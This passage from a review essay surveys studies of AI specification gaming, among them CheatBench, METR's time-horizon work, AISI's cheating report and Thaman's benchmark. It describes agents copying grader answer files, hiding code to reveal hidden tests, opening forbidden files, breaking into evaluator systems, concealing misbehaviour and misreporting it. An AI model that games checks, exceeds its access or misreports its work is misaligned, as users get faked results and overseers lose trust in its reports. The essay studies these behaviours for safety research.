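The review also warns that researchers may be unable to study the most dangerous behaviours realistically without taking irresponsible risks. This should be less of a problem for reward hacking, because a company can search ordinary coding work for faked test results without endangering anyone. OpenAI measured calculator hacking in about one in 2,800 ChatGPT conversation turns, which is the kind of evidence the 19 studies lack.

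### Newer measurements and how close they are to real use

Several of the eight settings that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues built resemble office work. In one, a sales agent is short of its quota on the last day of the quarter and can reach it only by logging invalid sales, such as sales a colleague made. In another, a customer service agent is supposed to give every customer a link for rating the conversation, and the researchers measured how much more often it left out the link for rude customers than for friendly ones. Across the eight settings, Grok 4 gamed its instructions most often and two Claude models least often.

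The researchers also compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. The training raised the gaming rate by 32 to 170 percent. The average increase was 301 percent in the coding settings and 43 percent in the others. Part of the increase may reflect greater skill, since some of the earlier models struggled to get far enough in the harder settings to game anything.

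These settings are still not very realistic. Language models play the customers, and two settings are multiple-choice questions in which the prompt reveals which answer will score well. The researchers kept these questions because they are easy to run. The rates are therefore poor forecasts for a real sales team. The comparison between the models in each pair is more useful because both faced the same artificial tasks. It suggests that products with a lot of this training, especially coding agents, deserve the most attention.

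Thaman's tasks are closer to everyday software work. An agent processes data, searches server logs or speeds up code, and an honest solution is available. The prompt doesn't mention cheating or oversight. The 13 models had exploit rates from 0 to 13.9 percent, and DeepSeek-R1-Zero had the highest. DeepSeek-V3, which has the same architecture and initial training, had a rate of 0.6 percent. This again suggests that reinforcement learning increases exploits, although the two models' later training differed in other ways too.

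File access strongly affected exploit rates in this benchmark. In one task, an agent running on OpenAI's o3 had to filter a long server log, which takes about eight steps if done honestly. It found a file of precomputed answers meant for the grader and copied them in two steps. When Thaman removed access to that file, the same agent did the task properly. Changes of this kind cut exploit rates by 88 percent, which implies a fall from about 6.5 percent to 0.8 percent, without reducing the number of tasks the agents completed. The exploit rate in a deployed product could therefore be well below the benchmark's, or above it, depending on how carefully the product is built.

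The benchmark is also too small to detect rare behaviour. Thaman gave each model 40 separate tasks and 35 chains of tasks. A model that cheated in 4 percent of runs would have about a one in 20 chance of completing all 75 without an exploit, so Claude Sonnet 4.5's result of zero exploits doesn't show that it never cheats. A test of this size would almost certainly miss anything as rare as calculator hacking.

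*CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine agents in ten categories of task, most with a planted opportunity to cheat. In one task, the agent has to use visual clues to work out where a photograph was taken, but the image's metadata points to a file with the coordinates. The agent is counted as cheating if it tries to read the file, but not if it only notices the pointer. Overall cheating rates ranged from 11.2 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 to 77.9 percent for Grok 4.7. In a protein-design task, Claude Opus 5 wrote that it shouldn't look at a colleague's designs, then opened them in its next step.

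For most tasks, the agents ran in their developers' own software, such as Claude Code and Codex, which is a point in the benchmark's favour. The situations are less ordinary, since many are job interviews or competitions in which the agent can easily get at someone else's answers. A person who needs help with a new problem usually has no answer file for the agent to copy.

The software engineering category is nearer to normal work because the agent has to fix an issue in a code repository, although the project's history contains the finished fix. Cheating rates in this category ranged from 0 to 68 percent. They aren't directly comparable with rates in the other categories because a task counts if any recorded attempt involved cheating. GPT-6 Sol's rate was 72 percent overall but 0 for software engineering, so the overall rate could easily mislead a company choosing a coding agent.

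METR (2026) encountered specification gaming while measuring models' "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete half the time. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a higher detected cheating rate than any other public model METR had tested with the same agent software. In one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that detailed the expected answer.

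METR estimated the model's time horizon at about 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success. Excluding attempts that involved cheating gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. Gaming had made it hard to measure the model's capabilities as well as its behavior.

METR's tasks are software jobs, and it wasn't trying to tempt the model, but the model could still exploit the automatic scoring. OpenAI also told METR about incidents from its internal use of its models, including attempts to get another copy of a model to hide evidence of misbehaviour. Internal use is closer to deployment than these tasks are, but METR gives no rate for the incidents. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, although METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

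### Do staged tests invite the behaviour?

Critics of these tests can point out that the results depend heavily on small details. One chess task asked agents to beat "current best-in-class chess algorithms". Cheating fell sharply when Phan and colleagues changed one sentence to ask agents to show their ability against other players instead. The software around a model also affects the results. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 cheated in an average of 41.6 percent of cases in Meta's own software and 96.6 percent in a general-purpose alternative.

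*ImpossibleBench* gives agents coding tasks whose tests contradict the written instructions. An agent that passes must have broken the instructions, which makes gaming easy to detect. But Phan and colleagues point out that an agent might reasonably decide that such a task is broken and openly repair it. A high rate of gaming on an unclear or impossible task may be due more to the task than to the model.

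Most of the surprises that Dharna and colleagues collected didn't come from staged tests. NetHack's hallucination-inducing mould wasn't added to tempt AI agents, and GenProg's developers wanted working programs, so it is hard to dismiss these cases as products of a test for cheating.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found something similar when it tested models' hacking skill. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model tried to cheat in some runs, though no prompt told them to. AISI tested five models with 475 runs each, according to Cloud Security Alliance's *Every Frontier Model Cheated* (2026). The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives GPT-5.4's cheating rate as 14.1 percent. AISI considers its figures lower bounds because its automatic monitor may miss some attempts. In one task that AISI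 had accidentally made impossible, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's systems.

These conditions also differed from ordinary use. In a hacking test, the model is told to attack something, and the dispute is over which targets it may attack. In some tests, AISI also turns on internet access and switches off the developers' filters, a combination it says doesn't reflect how the public accesses these models.

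Models therefore sometimes game their objectives without researchers provoking them, contrary to the objection. The objection is much stronger when applied to the laboratory rates of gaming, and anecdotes can't provide better estimates of those rates.

Staged tests with explicit rules may also underestimate gaming in ordinary jobs, where people rarely spell out every forbidden shortcut. Phan and colleagues found that reminders such as "Don't cheat!" can substantially reduce cheating, although Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated more when told to submit its own work.

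A model may also behave better when it suspects a test. Phan and colleagues saw no less cheating in runs where agents said they suspected one, but agents may not voice every suspicion. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, Apollo Research, another AI safety group, found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being tested far less often than GPT-5.5 did. GPT-5.6 Sol may have noticed tests less often or just written less about them.

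### Does a thin incident record show that the examples don't matter?

Specification gaming has occurred in deployed products, even though incident databases contain very little recognisable gaming. Calculator hacking reached ChatGPT's users, and people have posted screenshots of coding agents that faked their fixes. The scarcity of database entries therefore doesn't show that the laboratory examples are irrelevant to products.

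How strongly a thin record suggests that gaming is rare depends on how much more likely that record is if gaming is rare than if it is common. The chance of detection therefore matters a lot, as an example with invented figures shows. Someone starts out 50 percent confident that gaming is rare. They think a thin record has a 90 percent chance of arising if gaming is rare, and an 80 percent chance if gaming is common but hard to recognise. By Bayes' rule, seeing the thin record should raise their confidence to only 53 percent. If common gaming would usually make the news, so that the second figure was 10 percent, the same record should raise their confidence to 90 percent.

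For everyday gaming, the first pair of figures is probably closer to the truth. A user who suspects that an agent has cheated can't settle the matter by asking it. AISI found that models didn't consistently acknowledge their attempts to cheat, and described these attempts as wrong less than half the time. GenProg's failures also went largely unrecorded. Several publications had analysed its patches, but Qi and colleagues found no earlier systematic check of whether the patches were correct, and 96 percent of the reported repairs were wrong.

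The second pair is more reasonable for dramatic harm. A company whose systems an agent has broken into is likely to notice and complain, as Hugging Face did, so the thin record is decent evidence that gaming in products has seldom caused conspicuous disasters so far. It is much weaker evidence about delayed harm. If a coding agent games its tests and leaves a security hole that criminals use a year later, news reports will probably focus on the criminals rather than the agent.

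Past records may also be a poor guide to newer systems. On matched tasks, Phan and colleagues found that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro noticed fewer planted clues than several newer agents and less often acted on the ones they noticed. Agents may therefore be becoming more likely both to find an opportunity and to take it. However, AISI found no clear relationship between a model's capability and how often it tried to cheat.

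METR finds it reassuring in one respect that GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating was fairly obvious, because OpenAI's ability to catch it suggests that OpenAI would also catch worse behaviour. METR might worry more if future models appeared to misbehave much less, because they could have learned to evade detection. Incident databases have the same problem, since a fall in reported gaming would be good news only if someone had also checked that people and monitors could still detect it.
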